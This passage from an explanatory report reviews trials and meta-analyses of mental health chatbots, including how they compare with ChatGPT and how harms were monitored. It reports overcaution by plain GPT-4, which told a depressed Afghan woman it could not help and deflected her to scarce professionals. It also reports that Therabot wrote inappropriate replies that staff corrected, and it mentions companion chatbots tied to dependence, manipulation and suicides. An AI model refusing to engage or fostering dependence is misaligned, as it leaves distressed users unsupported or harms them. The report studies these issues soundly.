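The trials differed in more than their control groups. Therabot's participants were much more depressed at the start than Rosie's, and the chatbots had different purposes, so some of the decline down the table would probably have appeared even if every trial had used a waitlist.

The two rows for Kai avoid this problem because the students, the chatbot and the 12-week period are the same in both. Kai's advantage on depression is about two-thirds smaller against group therapy than against the waitlist. Its advantage on anxiety is no smaller, because group therapy had no effect on anxiety. An active control is therefore a harder test than a waitlist only if the control treatment works. Limbic's workbook may not have worked, given that the average participant looked at it for 16 minutes in total.

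A chatbot with only a small advantage over an active control can still be useful. If it helps as much as weekly group therapy and is available at two in the morning, a student on a long waiting list has good reason to want it. But that student could also use ChatGPT, and none of these trials used it as a control.

### Who was reading the conversations

During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. About 100 people used the chatbot and sent some 26,000 messages, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. At that rate per user, an app with 100,000 users would need around 13,000 corrections, and someone would have to read all the conversations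 to find them.

The 15 safety concerns don't show that Therabot made anyone suicidal. People with depression often have suicidal thoughts, and the waitlist group had no chatbot conversations in which staff could have noticed them. The 13 corrections are more direct evidence of a hazard, because the chatbot itself wrote those replies. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had gone uncorrected. The symptom scores therefore reflect the use of Therabot under researchers' supervision, and Heinz said that no generative system was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

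Woebot Health's trial of its generative version gave the language model much less freedom. A separate program screened everything users typed. If it detected signs that someone might harm themselves or others, it withheld the message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. It flagged at least one message from about a quarter of the people using the generative version and a sixth of those using the rule-based one. The clean record of the 2,207 generated replies is good evidence that the model stayed within its rules on ordinary topics, but it doesn't show how the model would answer a suicidal user, because the screening program was designed to withhold such messages from it.

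Neither version of Woebot led to a serious adverse event, or to any event the researchers attributed to the software. Users were about equally satisfied with both versions and reported equally strong bonds with them by the end, though those using the generative version had fewer exchanges with it (267 on average, against 342). The researchers did not set out to compare symptoms, so the trial can't show whether generated replies relieve depression better than scripted ones. It was also too small and, at two weeks, too short to establish that the two versions were equally safe. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* discloses that Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed most of the people who wrote it up.

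Limbic's trial has the most useful comparison of harms because the researchers asked both groups every week whether anything bad had happened to them, physically or mentally. In the app group, 37% reported at least one adverse event, compared with 38% in the workbook group. That is reassuring, because a workbook is a very low-risk treatment. But the events included falls and stress at work, and among 190 of them, a few cases of people upset by something the chatbot wrote would hardly show up. The researchers also reported no serious events "directly related to the intervention", which leaves open how many serious events occurred and how they decided which were related.

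Their analysis of symptoms had another weakness as a check for harm. Before comparing the groups, they removed five people from the app group and four from the workbook group because their scores had changed by an extreme amount. This is a common way to stop a few extreme values from distorting an average. But a safety analysis needs to find people who suddenly get much worse, and this rule would remove them along with anyone who had made a remarkable recovery.

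Kai also had human backup. Its software flagged signs of acute distress for licensed clinicians to review, and a support team was available around the clock. Tulbure (2026) reported no adverse events or inappropriate replies when students with mild symptoms used a generative CBT chatbot alongside group therapy, but it was an early feasibility study, and the students also had therapists.

These trials largely excluded the people in most danger. Dartmouth's Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or psychosis. Limbic excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Woebot Health excluded people who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year. The Kai trial excluded people with acute suicidality or current psychosis, as well as anyone already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. A company that puts a chatbot in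 an app store has no comparable way of knowing who will download it. Even with screening, staff in the Therabot trial had to step in 15 times over safety.

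## What do the trials show when they are pooled?

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate trials into an average that is usually more precise than any single trial's result. At least nine meta-analyses of mental health chatbots appeared between November 2025 and November 2026. Most found a small or moderate benefit for depression, but the results for anxiety conflict. None shows whether a therapy chatbot is more effective or safer than ChatGPT.

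### How researchers combine trials

To combine trials that used different questionnaires, researchers first convert each trial's result into an effect size, often Hedges' g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples. They then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to more precise trials.

If every trial estimated the same true effect, only precision would matter. But nobody expects four weeks of Therabot and a year of Rosie to have the same effect. A random-effects model assumes that each trial has a true effect of its own, and it estimates how widely those effects vary around their average. Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity and write its variance as τ² (tau squared). In the simplest version, each trial's weight is:

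weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

Here v is the uncertainty that comes from the trial's limited size. When τ² is much larger than v, trials of very different sizes get similar weights. Limbic Care's trial had 540 participants, while a Chinese trial of ChatGPT for patients consenting to a knee replacement had 55. Weighted by precision alone, the Limbic trial would count more than nine times as much. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled both trials and estimated τ², the variance between studies, at 0.33, which gives the Limbic trial only about 1.2 times the weight of the other. When results vary this much between trials, a small and poorly run trial can move the average almost as much as a large one.

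### The average chatbot and the next one

Zhang and colleagues pooled 14 randomized trials of chatbots that were at least partly generative. The average effect was 0.30 in the chatbots' favor (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59; 95% prediction interval −0.85 to 1.67).

The confidence interval for the average effect barely excludes zero, so generative chatbots probably help a little on average, though the benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to moderate. Someone building a new chatbot needs the prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new trial similar to those pooled. More trials would narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval would stay wide if the chatbots and their users still differed this much.

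If PHQ-9 scores have the same spread as in the ChatMind trial (5.7 points), the average benefit would be about 1.7 points, with a confidence interval from almost nothing to 3.4 points. The prediction interval would run from 4.8 points worse than the comparison group to 9.5 points better. If true effects follow a bell curve with the paper's average and variances, roughly three in ten would be below zero.

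A negative effect means that the comparison group did better than the chatbot group, which can happen without the chatbot making anyone worse. In one of the 14 trials, the comparison group could call a nurse hotline.

The published prediction interval is also centered on the wrong number. Its midpoint should be the average of 0.30, but it is 0.41, the estimate from a different model in the same paper. Recalculated around 0.30, the interval would run from about −1.0 to 1.6, which is no more helpful to a developer. The reported total of 6,314 participants looks wrong too. The sample sizes in the paper's table add up to about 2,400 for the 14 trials, so the researchers may have counted each person once per outcome.

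The range is wide partly because many of these chatbots did not provide therapy. The pooled trials tested Therabot and Limbic Care, but also a 20-minute chat with the companion app Replika, two programs for practicing spoken English, and ChatGPT answering patients' questions about anesthesia. Anxiety about an operation or an English class counted as a mental health outcome alongside generalized anxiety.

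Restricting the pool to depression doesn't make the next chatbot much more predictable. For depression alone, Zhang and colleagues found an average effect of 0.49 and a prediction interval from −0.51 to 1.54. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) pooled 11 trials that all used the PHQ-9. Even with a single questionnaire, the certainty of the evidence was very low, because the results were inconsistent and imprecise and some unfavorable trials may have gone unpublished. (Some papers write a benefit as a negative number, because symptoms fell. Here a positive number always favors the chatbot.)

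### Newer and narrower pools

A larger meta-analysis of generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, found a smaller benefit. Yesil (2026) reports in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* that the researchers pooled 20 randomized trials and found an effect of 0.21 on depression (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), or a little over one point on the PHQ-9. They then repeated the calculation with the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimate of τ², which is imprecise when there are few trials. The interval widened to −0.04 to 0.46, which includes zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and was not significant even by the first, more lenient method.

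Yesil warns health systems against paying extra for language models when rule-based programs do equally well. Choosing rule-based programs may save money, but these figures don't establish that the two kinds are equally effective. An interval from −0.04 to 0.46 is compatible with no benefit and with a larger benefit than most rule-based chatbots have shown.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants, all adults with symptoms. The effect was 0.40 on depression and 0.03 on anxiety. The interval for anxiety, −0.09 to 0.15, rules out all but a tiny benefit. Eight of the ten chatbots were retrieval-based, despite the term "AI-based" in the title. The pool includes the 2017 Woebot trial but not the trials of Therabot or Limbic Care, although both chatbots deliver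 CBT. The researchers searched again in August 2026, screened 817 more records and added no trials.

In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) found 31 trials in people aged roughly 15 to 39 and could pool 26 of them. Young people with a chatbot had less depression (0.43) and less anxiety (0.37) than those without one. When they divided the trials by dialogue method, retrieval-based chatbots had consistent benefits, while the results for generative ones were promising but inconclusive.

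*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares rule-based and generative chatbots, using 13 randomized trials and two studies with weaker designs. Four of the five authors work for the company Beijing Yuxin Technology. Rule-based chatbots had a small, significant effect on depression. Generative chatbots had a larger average effect, but it was not significant because only three studies measured it and the interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55. The difference between the two kinds was not significant for depression or anxiety.

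*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) pools the most trials, with 39 across every kind of chatbot. Eight of those trials tested generative chatbots.

| Meta-analysis | Chatbots | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Generative or partly generative | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
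| November 2026, as reported by Yesil | Generative | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| Du and colleagues | Generative | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Du and colleagues | Rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Yuan and colleagues | CBT, mostly retrieval-based | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Feng and colleagues | All kinds, young users | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.58) |
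| Sohn and colleagues | All kinds | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |

### Why the averages differ

The depression results look like seven separate confirmations, but many of the trials are the same. All ten trials in the CBT pool, for example, are also among the 39 that Sohn and colleagues found. On anxiety, the ten CBT trials show almost nothing and the larger pool shows a small benefit, so most of that benefit presumably comes from the other trials. They vary a great deal. In the larger pool, I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, is 94% for anxiety. (I² doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The prediction interval does that.)

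Results also vary with the severity of people's symptoms. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in clinical groups, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in the general population. A pool limited to people with symptoms, like the CBT one, will therefore tend to have a higher average effect than a pool that admits anyone. A simple explanation is that people with hardly any symptoms have little room to improve. Sohn and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern, since people who score very high once tend to score lower the next time. But that should happen in the comparison group as well, so it should mostly cancel out in a randomized trial.

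Researchers disagree about which chatbots are generative. Zhang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues list XiaoE as generative, while Sohn and colleagues list it as retrieval-based. Sohn and colleagues list XiaoNan, another Chinese chatbot, as generative, but Yuan and colleagues do not. When one side of a comparison has only three or eight trials, relabeling a single chatbot can change the result.

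Early claims that generative chatbots work better are hard to trust because they drew on few generative systems. In 2023, He and colleagues put chatbots' effect on depression at 0.29, while Li, Zhang and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 and reported larger benefits from generative systems. According to Sohn and colleagues, no earlier meta-analysis had included more than three generative chatbots. They included eight and found no significant difference between generative and retrieval-based chatbots, but they note that eight trials may be too few to detect one.

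The type of control group made no significant difference in either Sohn and colleagues' or Zhang and colleagues' pooled results. In the Kai trial, however, the chatbot's advantage on depression was much smaller against group therapy than against a waitlist. Zhang and colleagues' result may differ because they counted routine care and continued school support as active controls, and people in those groups may have received little more than they would have on a waitlist.

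The benefits that appear may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which Zhong and colleagues found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. Yuan and colleagues didn't calculate a follow-up effect because only four of their ten trials followed people after the program ended, and those four did so at different times.

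### How far to trust the trials

Reviewers usually rate a randomized trial for risk of bias in five areas: how researchers assigned people to groups, whether people received the intended treatment, how much data is missing, how researchers measured outcomes, and whether they reported results selectively. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials they reviewed to be at high risk. In the November 2026 meta-analysis, 14 of the 20 trials were at high risk and two were at low risk. Zhang and colleagues rated five of their 14 trials as high risk and the other nine, including Therabot's, as raising some concerns.

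Yet *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* rates seven of its 11 trials as having a low risk of bias and none as having a high risk. Much of the disagreement is about outcome measurement. Sohn and colleagues flagged this area more often than any other, while the more lenient paper rates every trial as low risk on it. The stricter view is more convincing because participants rated their own symptoms and usually knew whether they had a chatbot. A high-risk rating doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but in a comparison with a waitlist, any error would probably favor the chatbot.

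Unpublished trials are likely to have the same effect. Sohn and colleagues found signs that small trials with disappointing results for depression were missing. Zhang and colleagues estimated that clearly significant results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to be in their pool. Correcting for this raised their average from 0.41 to 0.54, with a very wide interval, when it should have lowered it. Fourteen trials are probably too few for the correction to work.

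All of these ratings concern symptom measurements, so a trial could get a perfect score and still have no way of detecting a dangerous reply.

### Companions and task-focused chatbots

Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots designed mainly for social interaction did better than those designed for a task, with average effects of 0.77 and 0.007 respectively. They suggest that a warm, attentive chatbot can make people feel supported, as a good relationship with a therapist does, and advise developers to design for empathy.

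The evidence for this is weak. The difference was significant (P = .04), but the effect of the social chatbots on its own was not (P = .06), and only seven of the 19 comparisons involved a social chatbot. The paper also defined "task-focused" broadly enough to include giving information, teaching a skill and guiding someone through mental health exercises, so a CBT program could be in the same group as a chatbot that explains an operation. The near-zero average therefore does not measure the effect of structured therapy alone. The trials also differed in their users and comparison groups, and none randomly assigned people to a social or a task-focused version of the same chatbot.

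If the finding is right, the warmth that relieves one user's symptoms might make another user rely on the chatbot too much. A pooled depression score would show the relief but not the overreliance. Zhang and colleagues also cite news reports of suicides linked to companion chatbots, and research on emotional dependence and manipulation.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

Articles about AI therapy often state that only 16% of generative chatbots for mental health have had proper clinical testing. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* gives the figure as 16% of "LLM-based chatbot interventions" and cites a review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues (2025).

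Hua and colleagues sorted 160 chatbot studies from 2020 to 2024 into three levels: technical tests, pilot studies of whether people would use the chatbot, and tests of whether symptoms improved. Of the studies of LLM-based chatbots, 16% tested whether symptoms improved and 77% were still in early validation. Across all kinds of chatbot, 47% of studies tested whether symptoms improved.

The 16% is a share of published studies, which can differ from the share of chatbots that have been tested. If researchers run five technical tests of a chatbot and then one good clinical trial, only one study in six has tested efficacy, even though the chatbot has been through a trial. The figure can also overstate the share of products tested, because an app that nobody has studied isn't counted at all. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog post that traced the figure to the same review, argues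 that the share of tested products is almost certainly lower than 16%. That is plausible, given how many apps are on sale, but neither the post nor the review counts products.

Other reviews get different percentages because they count different things. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* (2025) found that four of 55 papers on LLMs in mental health care, or 7%, had measured effects on treatment. The share rises to about 10% without the 14 reviews, surveys and opinion pieces, which were unlikely to measure such effects. The 16% figure is also becoming outdated. It covers studies up to 2024, before *NEJM AI* published the Therabot trial, and by November 2026 researchers could pool 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots.

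### Why no pool ranks therapy chatbots against ChatGPT

Comparing the average result of therapy chatbot trials with that of general assistant trials can't reliably show which kind of program works better, because randomization makes groups comparable only within each trial. Suppose researchers tested therapy chatbots on patients with depression and ChatGPT on healthy students. Going by Sohn and colleagues' averages for those two groups, the therapy chatbots would score about 0.64 and ChatGPT about 0.07, even if both programs were equally good. Statisticians can try to adjust for such differences, but with so few trials they can't adjust for many at once.

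Most of these meta-analyses also exclude the comparisons that would help most, those between a therapy chatbot and a general assistant. Zhang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues accepted only control groups without a chatbot, and Du and colleagues accepted only waitlists or no treatment, books, and human care. This is sensible if the question is whether chatbots work at all, because a control group that also used a chatbot would hide part of the effect. But a reviewer following these rules could use only part of the trial by Kuta and colleagues, keeping the comparison of ChatMind with questionnaires alone and discarding the comparison with ChatGPT.

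Zhang and colleagues' pool includes trials that used general assistants as treatments. Among them are the trials about knee replacement and anesthesia and a Pakistani trial of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for anxiety. Their results were averaged with Therabot's, so the 0.30 partly reflects the effect of general assistants. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (2026) concentrates on general-purpose models, but its pooled figures measure how well they screen for and diagnose conditions, which is little evidence of whether people feel better after talking to them.

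One review, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), kept the trials with chatbot controls and pooled them separately. It covers university students. Against no treatment or a low-intensity control, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41, based on three comparisons. Two further comparisons tested MYLO, a retrieval-based program that helps people work through a problem, against another conversational program. The estimate favored the control by 0.17, with an interval from 0.91 in the control's favor to 0.58 in MYLO's favor. These two small comparisons can't show that MYLO's design adds nothing, and they don't show how MYLO would fare against a modern general assistant.

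## Does a therapy chatbot relieve symptoms better than a general assistant?

A therapy chatbot may relieve depression slightly better than a general assistant, but the evidence is thin. In one randomized trial, ChatMind and ChatGPT relieved depression about equally. In another, a Mandarin-speaking therapy chatbot called Nancy did better than ChatGPT by about two points on the PHQ-9, but some of that trial's other results are hard to believe.

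Few researchers have made this comparison. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a review from December 2025, found 29 studies of ChatGPT in counseling. Researchers most often rated the quality of its replies. Only four of the studies tested whether it reduced anyone's mental health problems.

Some developers don't want to make the comparison. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team said in an interview for Spichak's *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (2026) that internal data show Therabot to be superior, but he won't test it against general models because he thinks they can be "profoundly unsafe". That is a good reason to keep suicidal people out of such a trial but a weaker reason not to run one at all, since the same article cites a survey in which 35% of American adults used AI tools for mental health support more than once a week. Trial participants could have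 closer supervision than any of those people get. The psychiatrist John Torous told Spichak that general models are improving so fast that companies selling specialized ones will have to test against them.

### ChatMind against ChatGPT

ChatMind provides solution-focused brief therapy, a goal-oriented form of talking therapy. The chatbot asks what the problem is and what the user hopes for, then helps them find a solution or a small step towards one. Someone who has stopped answering friends' messages might end a session by choosing one friend to write to. Kuta and colleagues asked the ChatMind group to do three sessions a week for three weeks, some about 10 minutes long and others about 30.

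Participants in the ChatGPT group were told to use the ordinary app, with no set program, three times a week for at least ten minutes and to talk about whatever was bothering them as if ChatGPT were an AI therapist. Many people who turn to ChatGPT for support presumably use it less regularly, so these instructions may have made it more helpful than it usually is.

The table shows how much more each chatbot group improved than the group that only completed questionnaires. In the last column, a positive number favors ChatMind.

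| Outcome | ChatMind | ChatGPT | ChatMind's lead over ChatGPT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 | 2.47 | 0.19 (−2.20 to 2.59) |
| Depression and its effect on daily life (ODSIS, 0 to 20) | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.59 (−1.12 to 2.29) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.57 (−1.70 to 2.83) |
| Well-being (WHO-5, 0 to 25) | 0.64 | 1.02 | −0.38 (−2.26 to 1.50) |

The only significant improvements were on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot made a significant difference on the ODSIS, which also measures depression. Woebot's trial with new mothers also found a significant improvement on one depression measure but not on another.

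The near tie on the PHQ-9 doesn't establish that the chatbots are equally good. The interval runs from ChatMind being 2.6 points better to it being 2.2 points worse, and a difference at either end would be about as large as the whole benefit of using a chatbot. Kuta's team planned the trial to detect an effect size of 1.24, which came from a study of human therapists and is larger than anyone would expect between two chatbots.

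The groups also ended up unequal, with 44 people in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in the group that only filled in questionnaires, although the researchers meant to divide people evenly. If a computer assigns each person independently, a split at least this uneven happens about one time in six, so it could be chance. Dropout could also explain it, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of when people were assigned. According to the abstract, 185 people were randomly assigned before 147 of them filled in the first questionnaire, but according to the methods section, the questionnaire came first. If people learned their group first, some may have left because they didn't like it, and the remaining groups would no longer be fully random. In the questionnaire group, 30% had not gone beyond high school, compared with 8% of the ChatGPT group. The researchers adjusted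 for this difference in education.

The researchers recruited partly through notifications in VOS, a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and the only reward for taking part was access to ChatMind. Many volunteers probably wanted to try it, and those assigned to ChatGPT got an app that anyone could already download for free. Their disappointment should have made ChatGPT look worse, but the two apps' results were almost equal.

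ChatGPT users also reported more use, with 38 of 60 completing all nine conversations, compared with 17 of 44 for ChatMind. But the researchers tracked ChatMind sessions through a promotional code, while ChatGPT users reported their own.

### Nancy against ChatGPT

*Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) describes a much larger trial. The researchers randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to Nancy, ChatGPT, an educational e-book or a waitlist, with about 125 people per group. Nancy runs on PsyLLM, a language model specialized for psychological counseling.

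After 28 days, Nancy's users had improved more than ChatGPT's users by 2.13 points on the PHQ-9 depression scale (95% interval 0.59 to 3.66; d = 0.44) and by 1.58 points on the GAD-7 anxiety scale (0.08 to 3.08; d = 0.35). Both differences are smaller than the change a patient would notice, according to thresholds from Bauer-Staeb and colleagues, and the interval for anxiety only just excludes zero.

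The preprint's abstract compares every group with Nancy, but subtraction gives the other comparisons. Nancy beat the waitlist by 2.95 points on the PHQ-9 and the e-book by 5.81, so:

ChatGPT's advantage over the waitlist = 2.95 − 2.13 = 0.82 points

E-book's advantage over the waitlist = 2.95 − 5.81 = −2.86 points

| Compared with the waitlist | Nancy | ChatGPT | E-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.95 better | 0.82 better | 2.86 worse |
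| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 1.90 better | 0.32 better | 1.45 worse |

Judging by the widths of the published intervals, the PHQ-9 figures for ChatGPT and the e-book could each be off by about 1.5 points in either direction. ChatGPT may have done nothing for depression, or it may have helped nearly as much as it did in the ChatMind trial. The e-book's deficit is too large to attribute to chance.

It is also very odd, because a booklet about mental health shouldn't leave people almost three points more depressed than getting nothing, even if it doesn't help. Perhaps people who had signed up to try a chatbot resented being given something to read, and so rated their symptoms as worse. The waitlist group was missing out too, but could look forward to a treatment. Reading about symptoms might also have made people notice more of their own. Or the estimates that replaced missing scores could be too high,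 if the e-book readers who kept answering were the ones who felt worst. The data could also contain a mistake.

Any of these explanations would cast doubt on the main result, because something other than therapy seems to have changed PHQ-9 scores by nearly three points, and Nancy's lead over ChatGPT is only about two. If disappointment caused the change, people who hoped for a new counseling chatbot and got ChatGPT may have been disappointed too.

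The results for mood don't fit either. Zhu's team found no significant differences between the groups in positive or negative feelings. Nancy's users ended up 5.81 points less depressed than the e-book readers, a very large effect (d = 1.10), so one would expect them to report fewer negative feelings.

If Nancy's advantage is real, it most likely came from the content of the conversations, where a specialized model ought to do better. Perceived empathy probably doesn't explain it, because users rated the two chatbots about equally empathetic (35.5 for Nancy and 34.9 for ChatGPT). Users also talked to them about the same amount, with a median of 17.2 turns for Nancy and 16.4 for ChatGPT on days when they used their chatbot.

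### One model, different instructions

Nancy and ChatGPT differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. Researchers can narrow this down by keeping the language model the same and changing only the rest of the system.

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) compared a general assistant with a therapy chatbot among 60 English-speaking women in Afghanistan. In January 2024, 20 of the women chatted for an hour with GPT-4, 20 chatted with GPT-4 instructed to act as a supportive listener, and 20 were on a waitlist. The instructions were to use simple, warm language, avoid judging the women's choices and not press them to recall traumatic memories. All the women filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), which runs from 0 to 42, before the chats and a week afterwards.

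| Average HADS score | Before | One week after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with listening instructions | 19.65 | 17.05 |
| GPT-4 without them | 17.35 | 20.50 |
| Waitlist | 18.55 | 20.20 |

The women with the supportive listener improved, while those with plain GPT-4 got worse. Their changes differed by 5.75 points, which the paper reports as an effect size of 1.10. That would be remarkable for a few lines of instructions and an hour's conversation, but 2.3 of those points come from the supportive-listener group starting with worse scores, and some of that could be regression to the mean. At the end, that group's scores were 3.45 points better than the other's.

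Plain GPT-4 did not clearly make the women worse, either. Scores on the waitlist rose too, and the two groups finished almost level.

The sample replies in the paper suggest why the instructions mattered. When a woman wrote that she felt depressed, the supportive listener reassured her, recommended professional help and offered to keep talking. Plain GPT-4 answered, "I'm unable to provide the help that you need," and advised her to talk to a professional or someone she trusted. Afghanistan has very few mental health professionals, and Sahab and colleagues note that seeking help carries a stigma there. A woman who got that reply still had most of an hour left with the program.

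The trial therefore compared a chatbot that would discuss the problem with one that tended not to. Neither chatbot remembered earlier parts of the conversation, a limitation that ordinary ChatGPT doesn't have. The result is good evidence that instructions can matter, but weak evidence that a therapy product would work better than an assistant that already discusses users' problems.

*Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate design. For eight days, 66 Farsi speakers each used one of three chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, without knowing which version they had. The first took users through 12 stages of a self-help therapy, with a separate software agent for each stage. The agents shared a memory of what users had told them. The second had the same therapeutic material and prompts in one long set of instructions. The third was close to plain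 GPT-4o.

Users found the staged version the most natural, rating it 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for the nearly plain version and 3.04 for the single-prompt version. Message length may explain this, since the staged chatbot wrote about 230 characters at a time, while plain GPT-4o wrote 635. But the versions did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or any other quality that users rated. The nearly plain version had the highest average rating for empathy.

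Elahimanesh and colleagues did not test whether symptoms improved. Their trial does show that adding therapeutic material to a chatbot's instructions isn't enough to make it more pleasant to use, because the single-prompt version did no better than the plain one.

### Higher marks from clinicians

Limbic's researchers have reported a much larger advantage for specialized design, but the advantage was in the quality of sessions. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) tested what the company calls a cognitive layer, the software that surrounds the language model in Limbic Care. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial*, this layer checks each incoming message for emotions, safety concerns and clinical patterns, then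 revises the model's draft reply before the user sees it.

In the trial, 227 people had a live text session with a language model alone, the same model with the layer, or a licensed human therapist. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Without knowing who or what had conducted each session, 22 clinicians scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how well a therapist delivers CBT.

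The company reported that models with the layer scored 43% higher than the same models without it. The clinicians also preferred them 83% of the time on criteria that included structure, clinical reasoning and avoiding harm. The layer helped all four models about equally.

This is good evidence that the layer makes a language model behave more like a CBT therapist, but it is less clear whether that helps people more. The scale gives higher scores for CBT techniques and session structure, which the layer was meant to supply. An assistant that calmed someone down by talking through a difficult phone call might score low because it never set an agenda. Clinicians rated models with the layer above the human therapists, but users rated the two similarly. The study included only six therapists, all working by text, so it can't establish how the layer compares with therapists in general.

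Rollwage and colleagues also examined recovery among people using Limbic's app. About 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the layer is most active in structured sessions, which users chose for themselves, so the gap may reflect differences between users, as with the earlier finding about Limbic's guided sessions. In the company's randomized trial, Limbic Care relieved depression no better than a PDF workbook, so high ratings for technique may not lead to much extra relief.

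### Why the two ChatGPT trials differ

The trials of ChatMind and Nancy had different headline results, but the two therapy chatbots did similarly well. ChatMind's advantage over no treatment was 2.67 points on the PHQ-9, and Nancy's was 2.95. ChatGPT's advantage was 2.47 points in one trial and about 0.8 in the other. Any explanation for the different results therefore has to involve ChatGPT itself, or how people used it and felt about it.

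Chance could be most of the answer. The number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a given effect is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a small effect of 0.2, or about one point on the PHQ-9, n is 392. The ChatMind trial had 44 and 60 people in its chatbot groups, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.56, or just over three points. The trial could easily have missed an advantage the size of Nancy's. With about 125 people per group, the Nancy trial could detect an effect of about 0.35.

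Nancy's 2.13-point advantage over ChatGPT is also well inside the ChatMind trial's interval. If both therapy chatbots had the same true advantage over ChatGPT, the two trials' results would differ by at least this much nearly one time in five. The random-effects average of the two trials is an advantage of about 1.4 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.2. This average is only a rough guide, because two trials are far too few to estimate how much the true effects vary.

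Language seems an unlikely explanation, although ChatGPT may be a better counselor in English than in Mandarin. Nancy's users rated ChatGPT as almost equally empathetic, which they probably wouldn't have done if its Mandarin were clumsy. *Self-help AI psychological counseling system based on large language models* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also reports a two-week randomized trial in Chinese with GPT-4o, the model that most of the ChatMind trial's ChatGPT conversations used. People using the counseling chatbot improved more than a control group on depression, anxiety and loneliness, though only the benefit for anxiety lasted another week. The researchers had given GPT-4o detailed counseling instructions, so the trial shows that the model can counsel in Chinese but not that it does so without such instructions.

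Instructions may matter more than language. Kuta's team told people to treat ChatGPT as a therapist. Someone who opens with "I'd like you to help me like a therapist would" is effectively writing a short version of the prompt a developer would give a therapy chatbot. If Nancy's comparison group used ChatGPT without that guidance, they may have got more general advice and less therapy. The results from Afghanistan make this plausible, but nobody has randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT with or without the guidance.

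The base model could matter too. Spichak reports that ChatMind runs on OpenAI's models, so Kuta's team was comparing an OpenAI model in a therapy app with an OpenAI model in a general one, which makes the near tie less surprising. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a psychologist at Stanford, says in the article that the trial did not use "a specially designed foundation model". PsyLLM is more specialized, which may explain Nancy's lead. But Nancy's trial compared two different models as well as two different designs, and either difference could have produced the result.

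Sponsorship doesn't explain the near tie, because ChatMind's parent company stood to benefit if ChatMind won. It could help explain Nancy's lead if people with a stake in Nancy ran that trial, though no funder is named in the abstract.

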